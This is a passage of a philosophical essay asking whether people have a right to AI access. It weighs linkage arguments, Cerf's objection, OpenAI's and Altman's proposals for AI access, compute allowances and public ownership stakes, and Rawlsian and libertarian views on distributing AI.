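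The heaviest users do not seem to have reached that point. Frazier writes that AI providers have been raising the price of tokens and that the largest firms are willing to pay millions anyway. He links to a May 2026 Reuters report that the law firm Kirkland would spend $500 million developing its own AI platform, enough to buy about two million people a year of the $20 monthly subscription. Anthropic's finding that better-paid tasks use about twice as many tokens also suggests that more compute is still worth buying for valuable work, though there are exceptions. Pharmacists earn roughly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

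Cheap models have not closed the gaps in use so far. The gap between the global North and South grew in every period Microsoft measured, although free chatbots were available throughout. American states are converging, but more slowly than before. Anthropic now estimates that they will reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. A lower price does little for people who have no internet connection or whose language the model handles poorly.

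A judge can reduce the advantage AI gives a landlord in court without waiting for AI prices to fall. If both sides may file only ten pages, the landlord has less use for an AI that can write 300.

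## The argument for a human right to AI access

A page limit would help the tenant in court without giving her any AI, but some writers think she has a right to AI itself. They argue that people increasingly need AI to make proper use of rights they already have, such as the right to a fair hearing. They rarely claim that using a chatbot matters for its own sake, as freedom from torture does. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a linkage argument, because it links a disputed right to one that most people accept. The columnist Anna Mae Yu Lamentillo (2025), in *Make access to AI a human right*, writes that rights to education, work, information and expression "presume practical means to exercise them", and that AI is becoming that means.

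### Rights to what other rights require

Henry Shue gave the best-known argument of this form in his 1980 book *Basic Rights*. He reasoned that if people have a right to anything, they also have rights to whatever they need to enjoy it. He was thinking mainly of physical security and subsistence. A woman may have a legal right to attend a public meeting, but she does not enjoy that right if gangs beat everyone who turns up. Shue thought society should guarantee people's rights against standard threats, meaning common and serious ones, but not against every imaginable threat.

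Shue called a right basic only if people need it in order to enjoy every other right. AI fails this test, since nobody needs a chatbot to worship freely. Defenders of a right to AI need a narrower version:

1. The neighbour has rights to education, free expression, political participation and a fair hearing.
2. He cannot adequately enjoy at least one of these without AI.
3. Other people can give him access to AI at a reasonable cost.
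4. Anyone with a right to something also has a right to what he needs to enjoy it adequately, if others can provide it at a reasonable cost.
5. So the neighbour has a right to AI.

A libertarian will reject premise 4, as Rand did when she denied that the right to speak entitles anyone to a printing press.

Even people who accept premise 4 must read "needs" strictly. If being useful were enough, the right to vote would include a right to a car, because driving is often the easiest way to reach a polling station. The meaning of "adequately" also matters because, as the philosopher James Nickel pointed out, how much support a right needs from other things depends on how fully a country means to realise it. If the right to education requires only that children learn to read and count, AI is unnecessary, but it might be necessary if every child should have individual tuition.

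### The case for free internet access

Merten Reglitz, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, made the closest existing argument in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020). The paper defends a right to internet access that is uncensored, unmonitored, and publicly funded for people who cannot afford it. Reglitz holds that any human right must protect something essential to a minimally decent life and must be a proper matter of international concern, so that other states should step in if a person's own state cannot or will not act.

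One of Reglitz's examples is a pupil in Rio de Janeiro whose school the city planned to demolish before the 2016 Olympics. Thousands of people joined her online campaign, and the city gave up the plan within 72 hours. Opponents of a trade treaty between Europe and the United States collected more than 3 million signatures online. These cases show that the internet is an excellent way to put pressure on the powerful, but not that people need it. Reglitz allows that people could have protested against the treaty offline, though it would have been much harder.

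Reglitz is more persuasive when he compares people who are online with people who are not. Where few people have the internet, everyone can speak and organise by letter or at public meetings. Once most people are online, anyone who is not is left out of much of the debate. Reglitz likens this to a crowd in which only some people have megaphones. He also cites Rawls, who thought equal political liberties on paper were not enough if some people had no fair chance to influence politics.

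AI is more like a way to amplify speech than a place to meet. A resident needs the internet to attend an online meeting, but he doesn't need AI to attend it or say what he thinks. If AI-written letters crowd out his own letter to the city council, giving him AI would add more letters, and he might get a better hearing if the council invited a random group of residents to speak. However, AI can help some people whom the internet alone does not. A website may become useful to a woman who never learned to read if a model reads it aloud and answers questions in her own language.

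Reglitz also addresses cost, using an argument from the philosopher John Tasioulas. One person's interest has to justify only that person's share of a system, not the whole system. If a basic AI service for 50 million people cost $1.2 billion a year, the neighbour's interest in it would have to justify spending $24 a year. Not everyone would need the best technology at once, either. Reglitz compares internet access to the right to health, under which poor states must provide basic care and improve it over time. He suggests that these states begin with shared connections in places such as libraries.

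The internet is a weaker legal precedent for a right to AI than the supporters who cite it suppose. Jesse Tomalty argues in *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?* that headlines were misleading when they announced that the United Nations had made internet access a human right, because the UN had only passed a resolution. According to Reglitz's *Free Internet Access as a Human Right* (2025), the UN has still not recognised a right that guarantees people a connection.

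### Cerf's objection

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, opposed calling internet access a human right. Soffer (2012), in *Vinton Cerf on Internet Access as a Human Right (Not)*, sums up his newspaper article: "technology is an enabler of rights, not a right itself". Cerf gave the example that people once needed a horse to make a living, but the right that mattered was the right to make a living. A legal right to a horse would be of little use today, since most people have nowhere to keep one.

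The usual reply is that a right to a means is still a right. A lawyer is only a means to a fair trial, but a poor defendant still has a right to one, and the state violates that right by making him stand trial without one. In its 1963 ruling on this right, the US Supreme Court called lawyers in criminal courts "necessities, not luxuries". Reglitz makes the same point about literacy, which people need mostly for what it lets them learn and do.

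This reply also answers the objection that a human right must be one that people in every century could have claimed. People have always had reason to want a fair trial, but they did not need a lawyer to get one until courts had professional prosecutors and thousands of pages of rules.

Cerf is still right that a derived right to something lasts only as long as people need that thing. A farmer without a horse in 1850 may have had a serious complaint, but a farmer without one today would not. That is a good reason to keep particular products out of constitutions, which are hard to amend.

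Cerf was more sympathetic to making internet access a civil right, which a legislature creates, and mentioned the American policy of universal telephone service. Universal service brings affordable communications to rural and low-income users. Brett Frischmann (2026) describes how it began with local telephones and grew to include broadband, and he expects people will soon discuss extending it to AI. A legislature could make that extension without deciding whether a human right to AI exists.

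### When people need AI

In *Access to Generative AI* (November 2026), Ziad Reslan, Kim Malfacini and Kevin Chen examine whether AI is turning from a luxury into a right. A technology that starts out expensive and scarce may become cheap, common and indispensable. They think it often becomes a right once people can no longer take a meaningful part in society without it.

Only the last of these changes creates a right. Microwave ovens are cheap and common, but someone without one can cook on a stove. A patient whose kidneys have failed needs dialysis, even though it is expensive and rare. A low price does make a duty to provide something easier to justify.

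For the linkage argument to succeed, three things have to be true of a particular person and task:

- The person needs AI to exercise a right adequately and does not merely find it helpful.
- No other adequate way is open, perhaps because an institution has closed it.
- Somebody can provide AI that is good enough for the task at a reasonable cost.

In most of the United States, tenants facing eviction have no right to a free lawyer. New York City passed a law in 2017 to provide lawyers for poorer tenants, and a tenant who has one does not need a chatbot. Elsewhere a tenant may have no adequate help. She never had a lawyer to lose, but she is no better off than if hers had been withdrawn. The third condition is doubtful. In *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, Milan Markovic quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's hope that AI could help courts meet urgent needs with limited resources. Markovic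 agrees that AI will matter more and more to people without lawyers but finds such optimism too simple. If a chatbot invents a rule and the tenant relies on it, she may do worse than without it. She has a good claim to competent help, but a claim to AI only if it provides that help and nobody offers anything better.

A child with a good teacher and textbooks can get an adequate education without AI, and the Turkish trial suggests that an ordinary chatbot may set her back. But if her school set homework that pupils could do only with AI, it should provide the AI, just as it should provide the equipment for a compulsory chemistry lesson.

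In March 2025 President Trump revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to help people with limited English use their services, leaving each agency to decide which language services to keep. Suppose an agency closes its interpreter line and then writes to an immigrant who reads only Vietnamese, asking for documents she must send to keep her benefits. She needs to understand the letter, she can no longer call the interpreter line, and a free model can translate it at almost no cost. Her case meets all three conditions, though it might not if models translated her language badly because it had too little digital text.

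The argument works in the immigrant's case, but it supports only a right to a reliable translation, which is much less than a monthly quota of tokens. Her claim is against the agency, which could meet it by reopening the interpreter line.

Many claims to AI for particular tasks could add up to a general right to it. If courts, schools, employers and public offices all assumed that people had AI, it would be simpler to give everyone an account than to make a separate arrangement for each form and letter. But most of these institutions still accept work that people do without AI, so the argument does not yet support a general right.

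### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Chris Lehane (2025), head of policy at OpenAI, proposes a general right to AI access. He compares AI to electricity and clean water and says that nobody should be shut out of modern life for lack of money. He argues that useful, free AI tools should be widely available, but the right he proposes does not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". His framework has six parts: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety.

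Lehane gives most of the work to governments. He wants them to teach people to use AI, adopt it in their own agencies, release government data, speed up planning for power stations and data centres, and change their purchasing rules so that contracts do not go only to long-established suppliers. OpenAI would mostly continue what it already does, since most of its users have free accounts. Lehane does not mention any duty OpenAI would have towards the neighbour if it closed his free account or filled it with advertisements. However, he also wants people to be able to take their data and preferences to a competitor, which could work against OpenAI's interests.

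OpenAI returned to the idea in an April 2026 policy paper, which also proposed a public wealth fund. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that presents the paper, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to choose among them. The company also offered researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in model credits. Inviting people to choose among ideas is a sensible way to start a policy discussion, but it does not fit the language of rights, because if the neighbour had a right to AI, legislators would not be free to choose a different proposal instead.

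A company that calls its product a right may be sincere, but it stands to gain if the claim is accepted, because governments may then have to pay for the product. Lehane's job does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to ask who gains from each duty he proposes. Cheaper power and faster planning would help OpenAI whether or not the neighbour ever got a better account. A milder caution applies to the article by Reslan, Malfacini and Chen. Frazier and Reslan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, introduce Reslan as a member of OpenAI's product policy staff.

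Frazier wants Congress to fund an allowance of tokens, but he worries that depending on a single private company for access could produce a "tokenocracy of a different sort". He also criticises a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to distribute advanced AI by auction, because an auction does not guarantee anyone a share.

Other supporters of a right to AI rely less on companies. Lamentillo, in Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), wants public options in libraries, schools and clinics, and open standards so that AI serves local languages properly. *The Fourth Utility*, posted on the European Commission's online forum Futurium, proposes extending universal service rules to computing and funding this with a levy on the energy that data centres use. Unlike Lehane's essay, this proposal answers O'Neill's question about who has the duty, because it specifies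 who must pay.

### A free baseline and the strongest models

The linkage argument supports only as much AI as people need to enjoy their other rights. It is therefore consistent with Lehane's exclusion of the strongest models, even if that exclusion can seem to offer poor people second best. If a free model translates the agency's letter correctly, the reader has no grounds to complain that a better one exists.

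He may mean by "unmediated" that nobody should use the strongest models without safeguards. In that case the limit should apply equally to people who pay, as would the kind of ban Nozick allowed on risky activities. Or he may mean that the public should get the weaker models free while companies sell the stronger ones. That limit concerns cost, and safety does not justify it, because a model that is safe enough for a customer paying $200 a month is probably safe enough for someone who doesn't pay.

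Most people cannot afford the most expensive AI plans. The newsletter *Artificial Intelligence for the few* estimates that a year of OpenAI's top subscription costs more than the average annual income in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, and that only the top 20% of American earners can afford it. Reglitz cites a standard for the internet under which access is affordable if a gigabyte of data costs no more than 2% of the average monthly income. If we apply the same 2% to AI, a $20 monthly subscription is affordable to someone who earns at least $1,000 a month, and a $200 one to someone who earns at least $10,000.

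These figures matter only if people need the expensive plans, and most rights can be exercised without them. In *Universal Basic AI Access*, Špecián and Špeciánová (2025) propose basic access for everyone because they fear that current patterns of use may widen digital divides.

A fixed baseline is least adequate when people use AI against each other. Tom Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap. Lehane wants free tools to keep improving, which would help. But if they always stayed a year behind paid ones, the immigrant would get better translations every year, while a tenant using them would always be a year behind a landlord who pays. If she needs AI for a fair hearing, no fixed number of tokens could guarantee her one, because how much she needs depends partly on what he has.

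### A right to shape AI

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use "Right to AI" to mean that people should help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and which risks are acceptable. This is quite different from Lehane's proposal. Their model is the "right to the city", which the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre proposed in 1968 against the idea that experts should plan cities for their residents.

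They describe four levels of participation. At the lowest, people are consumers who use AI services and perhaps fill in a survey. At the second, companies take some account of what users tell them. At the third, governments set the rules, and at the highest, citizens have control. The lowest level would almost fully satisfy Lehane's right.

In Hohfeld's terms, Lehane wants people to have a claim to a service, while Mushkani and colleagues want them to have a power to change what AI developers may and must do. A person could have either without the other. The neighbour might have a free account but no say in how the model handles his dialect, or he might sit on a local AI council but have no computer at home.

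Mushkani and colleagues give four reasons for this power. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Minorities' values may otherwise disappear from AI systems that learn from large datasets. A few companies should not control what everyone comes to believe. Finally, the public produced much of the data these systems learn from.

The first reason is too broad as it stands. Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect each of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. A company could likewise argue that even if its decisions about its own model affect many people, those decisions are not theirs to make.

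The case for letting people take part is much stronger when the decision was already a public one. If a welfare office uses a model to decide whose benefits to investigate, a citizen has a claim to take part because the office acts in his name and with his taxes. He would have this claim even if a private company had built the model. The argument that people have a claim because their writing was used to train models raises questions about consent and ownership that the copyright cases have left open, and it would give more to people who wrote a great deal than to people who wrote nothing.

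Mushkani and colleagues recognise that participation can be a sham, in which officials collect opinions and then do as they like. They want local councils, public audits and cooperatives that manage data. Taking part in these would require free time, which is also unequally distributed. A retired lawyer can attend a monthly council more easily than a nurse who works nights. They also write that the United Nations has recognised internet access as a fundamental right, which overstates the UN's position.

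### The right to science and Canada's strategy

International law already contains a right that could cover AI. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, which include Canada and China. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, signed it but never ratified it.

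The treaty requires states to work towards its rights using the resources they have, but not to deliver everything at once. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty explained article 15 in its General Comment No. 25, which is influential but not binding. It thought states should prioritise, among other things, access to scientific applications that are critical for health and other social rights. An AI tool that finds cancers early might qualify for this priority, but one that organises calendars would not. The committee's position is close to the linkage argument.

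Article 15 also protects authors' interests in what they write and discover, so anyone who cites it to demand cheaper access to AI would have to consider the writers whose books were used to train it. The committee has said that this protection belongs to human authors, so a company could not use it to defend its ownership of a model.

Anna-Maria Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, uses the right to science to criticise how Canada and other states have handled AI. She says the right covers taking part in science, having access to its benefits, and being protected from its harms, and she focuses mainly on the first. She argues that states must inform and consult the public about important technologies before they are widely used. Residents can sometimes block a data centre, but by then companies have already decided what the technology is for and who will bear its risks. She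 considers the failure to inform and consult the public early enough a violation of human rights, not just bad policy. The duty falls mainly on the state, although companies may have responsibilities too.

Canada did consult the public on its national strategy of 4 June 2026, which drew on more than 11,000 submissions from the previous autumn, according to Torys' *AI for All* (2026). Hubert's argument suggests that this consultation came late, since ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then.

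Her standard is hard to apply to models that foreign companies train abroad. Canada could not have held hearings on ChatGPT's design before its release, and OpenAI would have had no duty to attend. The Canadian government could have asked Canadians earlier how it should use such models and which research it should fund. Her criticism is strongest when applied to choices like these, which the government controls.

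Other critics want firmer law. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, calls the strategy "legally thin" because funding and voluntary frameworks do not give people enforceable rights. Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak (2026), in *Should we try to patent the sun?*, write that the right to science is under pressure as Canada carries out the strategy. They point out that a Canadian, John Humphrey, put this right into a draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the current strategy, a Canadian may benefit from training or a public programme but could not go to court if the government cancelled it.

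### Whether new rights weaken old ones

Many people who care about human rights dislike adding new ones. If every important good becomes a human right, governments may take each right less seriously, and may boast about the rights that are cheap to provide while neglecting the others. Lamentillo accepts that nobody should create new rights lightly, but thinks AI is important enough to justify one.

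This worry only partly applies to derived rights, because they add no new goal. If the immigrant needs a translation to keep her benefits, providing it is part of respecting a right she already has. The worry is justified where AI is useful but not necessary, as is usually the case for homework.

A right to AI could also weaken older rights by replacing them. Suppose a government closes its legal aid offices, gives every tenant a chatbot, and announces that it has honoured the right to AI. A tenant who lost her home because of the chatbot's mistake could complain that her rights were violated if she was legally entitled to competent help, but not if she was entitled only to AI, which she received. It is therefore usually better to treat AI as one way of meeting an older right than to list it separately.

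Reglitz prefers a separate right for the internet because internet access is not just a version of free speech or free assembly. A separate right to AI would likewise cover uses that nobody has foreseen, and it would be easier to remember and cite. South Korea's government has already called AI access a basic right. But the case for a separate right is weaker for AI than for the internet, because AI mostly helps people do things they can also do in other ways.

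### A right to do without AI

Many rights include the liberty not to use them. Freedom of speech allows people to stay silent, and freedom of religion allows them to have no religion. A right to AI should at least leave people free to refuse it. Libertarians will agree, since forcing someone to use a chatbot interferes with them as much as forbidding it does.

The liberty to refuse AI is worth little if refusing means losing one's benefits. The Manila Bulletin version of Lamentillo's essay therefore adds a right to opt out and reach a human being, especially in health, finance and justice. This is a positive right, and it may cost more to provide than the AI. If a chatbot answers a question for 5 cents and a clerk does it for $6, a government that handles a million such requests a year saves nearly $6 million by using only the chatbot. Taxpayers can reasonably ask how much they should pay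 to accommodate people who dislike chatbots.

They should pay more where a mistake would be serious or hard to correct. A chatbot is enough for someone who wants to know when the library opens, but someone disputing the loss of his benefits has good reason to want a person who can listen and change the decision.

Reglitz writes that "non-engagement is not an option" with the internet, because contemporary life already depends on it. Life does not yet depend on AI in the same way, and a right to do without AI could help prevent that dependence. The linkage argument depends on people having no adequate alternative. If every public office had to keep a counter and a telephone line, fewer people would need AI to exercise their rights, so fewer would have a claim to it.

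The two rights can still coexist. A deaf man may be able to reach a clerk in person but need AI captions to understand her. A woman may speak a language that no interpreter in the country knows and have only an AI model to translate for her. An open counter is not an adequate alternative for them, and the office should provide the AI as well.

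## Giving people AI, money or a share of ownership

An office that provides AI captions for a deaf man meets an immediate need. A government that wants to help everyone could also provide AI directly, by handing out accounts, or it could give people money and let them decide whether to buy one. It could also give them shares in the companies that sell the accounts, so that they gain when those companies do well even if they never use AI.

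### Twenty dollars of AI that is worth eight

In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the American economist James Tobin (1970) coined the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that a society should distribute certain scarce goods less unequally than people's ability to pay for them, without necessarily making incomes more equal. Tobin noticed that people who tolerate large differences in cars and clothes often object to differences in food, medical care and legal help.

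Economists usually reply that money would do the recipients more good. Suppose the government spends $20 a month on AI credit for the neighbour, who would pay only $8 for it himself. If the government gave him $10 in cash instead, he would be $2 better off and taxpayers would save $10.

This reply fails if the government can get the AI cheaply enough. If the company sells the government its idle night-time capacity for $5 a person, the neighbour gets something worth $8 to him, which is better than $5 in cash. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) includes such savings among the usual reasons for giving people a thing instead of money, and also mentions benefits to others. If AI helps the neighbour fill in his tax return correctly and saves the tax office $15 of staff time, the $20 credit produces $23 of benefit, $8 for him and $15 for the tax office. Finally, people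 may choose badly. Someone might value AI at $8 only because he has never tried it, but a free month would fix that, so his ignorance does not justify paying for his account for life.

Tobin allowed exceptions of his own. Democracies forbid the neighbour to sell the customer his vote, although any good economics student can prove that both would gain. They do so because equal votes would mean little if rich people could buy them up. Equal rations also make sense when supply is fixed, as food may be in wartime. Suppose ten people want AI and the data centre can provide only 100 hours. If each gets another $20 to spend on it, they will bid up the price and still have 100 hours between them, whereas an equal ration guarantees the neighbour 10. Once the company can build more servers, the extra spending will pay for them and the case for rationing weakens.

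Tobin preferred giving people cash to providing most goods directly. He supported a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 policies for responding to large-scale displacement of workers by AI. It also builds its strategy on a negative income tax. The assessment was automated, so it is weaker evidence than the experience of a country that had tried the policy.

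### Medical care, haircuts and social meanings

Giving people particular goods can also be defended by appeal to what the goods are for, regardless of what people would pay for them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Idea of Equality* (1962) that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. If two people have the same illness and only one can afford treatment, then treatment depends on money as well as illness, and money has nothing to do with the purpose of medicine.

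Nozick asked why Williams's reasoning about medicine would not apply to barbers. A barber may serve whoever pays, or whoever he enjoys talking to. Nobody thinks he must start with the person who most needs a haircut, or that a gardener must start with the most overgrown lawn. Nozick saw no reason why a doctor should be less free than they are just because medicine has a purpose. Williams's defenders can answer that illness matters more than untidy hair. That is true, but their claim then rests on the importance of the need rather than on the purpose of medicine, and they still have to show who must pay to meet that need.

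Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave a different answer in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thought that how a good should be distributed depends on what it means to a society's members. Communities in medieval Europe provided pastoral care but left people to buy their own medical care. Later Europeans began to provide medicine publicly because they had come to see a long life as something everyone needs, which they never thought about haircuts. Dworkin objected that Americans have no shared understanding of medicine to rely on, since they disagree about whether it should go to those who can pay. The lack of a shared understanding is at least as serious a problem for AI, which is so new that many people have never used it.

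AI also has no single purpose. In one evening the neighbour might ask a model about a lump on his neck, a letter from a court and a rhyme for his aunt's birthday card. If Williams is right, medical advice should be distributed according to need, and legal help perhaps according to what a fair hearing requires, but no such rule seems to apply to help with a birthday rhyme.

AI resembles money in this respect. Walzer wanted to stop money from buying things like votes and verdicts, not to give everyone the same amount of it. A similar policy for AI would limit its influence in particular institutions, as page limits on court filings do, and provide it where a hospital or a court already owes people help. Neither Williams nor Walzer offers much support for a monthly quota of AI that people may use for anything.

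### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman suggested such a quota on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute", referring to a model that did not yet exist. People could use their slice, resell it, or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him on the appeal: "You own like part of the productivity."

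Altman did not explain who would pay for the compute. The right to resell it makes the grant much more like money. Suppose the neighbour's slice is a fixed fraction of the data centres' capacity, and he sells it for $20 a month to help with his rent. If companies install ten times as many chips and the price of compute falls to a tenth, his slice still sells for $20. If the price falls to a hundredth instead, he gets $2, although he could do ten times as much with the slice himself as before. If a rival releases a better model, he may find no buyer.

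A grant of compute protects people who use it against rising AI prices, but gives people who sell it an unpredictable income. If most people sold, the buyers would mainly be businesses. The government could then auction the compute and send each person an equal share of the proceeds, so that people wouldn't have to sell it themselves.

A ban on resale would ensure that everyone keeps their access to AI, but it could be criticised as paternalistic. If the neighbour values his credit at $8 and the customer would pay $15 for it, the ban stops him from making a sale that would leave him $7 better off. A school may reasonably stop a ten-year-old from trading his AI tutor for sweets, but restricting an adult requires a stronger justification, such as the danger that lenders will press poor people to sign away their credit for years ahead. A milder rule would let people sell this month's compute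 but not next year's. Trammell and Ho mention a similar limit on how much people could borrow against future cash payments.

A cash trial that Altman backed gives little support to the fear that people waste money. According to TechSpot, the trial paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. Results published after the podcast showed that people who got $1,000 increased their spending most on things like food, rent and transport. They also worked about 1.3 hours a week less than those who got $50, which some taxpayers would count against giving cash.

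### Altman's return to shared ownership

Altman first proposed sharing ownership rather than compute. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed taxing companies and land to share the wealth from AI. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult would receive money and shares. If the companies paid in newly issued shares and nobody sold any, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

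In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Three Observations*, that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He added that driving down the cost of AI as far as possible might have the same effect. He did not say how large the budget would be or who would supply it.

By 2026 Sam Altman was again arguing for ownership. In June he met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who had just proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership…* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman said he too wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%.

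A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares. Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), which relays the report in Persian, values the stake at $42.6 billion and says Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give 5% too. He had first raised the idea in early 2025, around the time he wrote about a compute budget, so he may never have thought of shares and compute as alternatives.

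### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to "seed" it.

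Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague, and the missing details would determine who pays. If AI companies had to contribute shares, their current owners would bear the cost. If the government bought the shares with tax money, taxpayers would bear it, and the purchases might raise the share price for the current owners. The Decoder quotes the paper's warning that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI", but only a compulsory contribution would make those firms give anything up.

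In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a voluntary scheme that commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic and might make large donations to charities or payments to particular groups of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support.

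| Proposal | Who pays in | Who holds the shares | What people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's levy, 2021 | Large companies, 2.5% a year, and landowners | A fund, then citizens | Money and shares |
| OpenAI's fund, April 2026 | Undecided | A public fund | Possibly the returns, in cash |
| Sanders's stake, June 2026 | The largest AI companies, 50% once | A public fund | A share of the wealth |
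| OpenAI's offer, July 2026 | OpenAI, and perhaps its rivals, 5% each | The US government | Undecided |
| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | Anthropic, 5% or more | A company that Anthropic owns | Whatever the fund decides to give |

The proposals differ even more in size than in their rules. Divided among 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is about $125 each. An annual payout of 4% would give each person $5, enough for about a week of a $20 monthly subscription. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the value of Sanders's stake at $7 trillion, which would pay each person about $820 a year at the same rate. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's fund and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children together equal roughly two days of the country's pay. All these figures depend on share prices, which could fall, and a 50% levy might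 itself make investors pay less for AI companies.

### Property-owning democracy

Rawls argued that ownership matters as well as income. He thought welfare-state capitalism is unjust even when it guarantees a decent minimum, because it lets a small class own most of the productive assets and then tops up other people's incomes. He preferred either liberal socialism or a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. In a property-owning democracy, people start out with a fair share of capital and education, so that fewer need help later and no small group controls the economy and, through it, politics.

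Suppose the customer owns a data centre and the state taxes her to send the neighbour $820 a year. If he instead owned shares that paid him $820, he would have the same income. But he could also vote at the company's meetings, and the legislature could not end his income just by leaving it out of next year's budget.

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. They consider a future in which AI and robots could replace most human labour. A basic income gives citizens control only through their votes for politicians. A state wealth fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder, while shares in people's own names let them cast those votes themselves. The option they imagine giving people the most control is a switch for each person that could shut down some valuable machine, so that people could still do something like strike once nobody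 needed their work.

They raise the possibility because workers' power to strike may partly explain why democracies and welfare states grew. If so, a state might stop supporting people whose labour it no longer needs. They also give a good reason to doubt this, since rich countries already make large payments to retired and disabled people, who have little power to strike.

OpenAI's fund would only partly achieve a property-owning democracy. Citizens might receive dividends, but a public body would hold the shares and decide how to vote them. Putting the shares in people's own names would be closer to Rawls's idea, but it would bring back the problem of resale. Ownership would start to concentrate again if people sold their shares to pay for things like roof repairs. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would also leave people with an asset they couldn't use in an emergency.

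### Furendal's case for collective ownership

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Markus Furendal (2024) examines four arguments for making AI companies wholly or partly collective property. One is based on past contributions. AI models learned from text and pictures that whole societies produced, and a single person's contribution is worth almost nothing on its own. Furendal suggests treating this material as a commons that companies have enclosed, much as landowners once enclosed common fields. Everyone would then deserve compensation, including people who never wrote anything.

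A sceptic can answer that text, unlike a field, is non-rival, like a stream that still flows to the next power station after one company has used it. Furendal replies that human-written text will never be so easy to exploit again, because the internet is filling with AI-written text and the news sites that paid people to write are losing money. He may be right, but developers have built much better models since he wrote, so early access to human text has been less decisive than he suggests.

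Furendal accepts that the commons argument, even if it succeeds, supports compensation but not necessarily collective ownership, because a tax could pay for a basic income. The argument also gives no reason to limit a fund to one country. A woman in Malawi has as good a claim to humanity's writing as an American has, but OpenAI's offer would give her nothing.

Furendal next argues that automation could undermine the welfare state by moving income from wages, which governments tax heavily, to capital. Higher taxes on capital might solve this, but he prefers to add a citizens' fund, partly because people resent taxes less if they see the payments as dividends. This reason is political, since a 20% tax on a $10 billion profit and a 20% share of it both bring in $2 billion.

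The two remaining arguments concern democracy. Furendal cites Robert Dahl's claim that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is justified in governing businesses too. Libertarians will reject the comparison, since it is much easier to leave a company than a country. Furendal finds the second argument more compelling, that AI companies may become powerful enough to block the laws meant to control them. For example, a company might threaten to move its data centres abroad if a country raises its taxes. Public directors on the company's board might remove this power, but redistributing its profits afterwards would not.

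A small stake would not be enough for that. Furendal notes that some founders keep control through shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The public could then own half of a company's value and still lose every vote.

Other proposals go further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or developing AI through an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Participatory AI* (2025) proposes that workers own the AI tools they use and that communities govern the systems that affect them. Office staff who owned their scheduling software could stop it from monitoring their breaks, which a dividend of $5 a year would not let them do.

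But Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites can control publicly owned AI too. An unpopular government that owned the country's main AI company could use it against its opponents, who might reasonably prefer several private companies.

### Libertarian objections to public stakes

On Nozick's theory, if the shareholders acquired their shares justly, a law that takes half of those shares violates their rights, and calling the public "owners" doesn't change that. Furendal partly concedes this, presenting citizens' funds as a way to get round people's feeling that redistribution is expropriation, not as a refutation of it. Someone who already accepts taxes on profits has no obvious principled reason to reject a non-voting stake that raises the same money. A voting stake goes further because it also gives the state a say in how the company is run.

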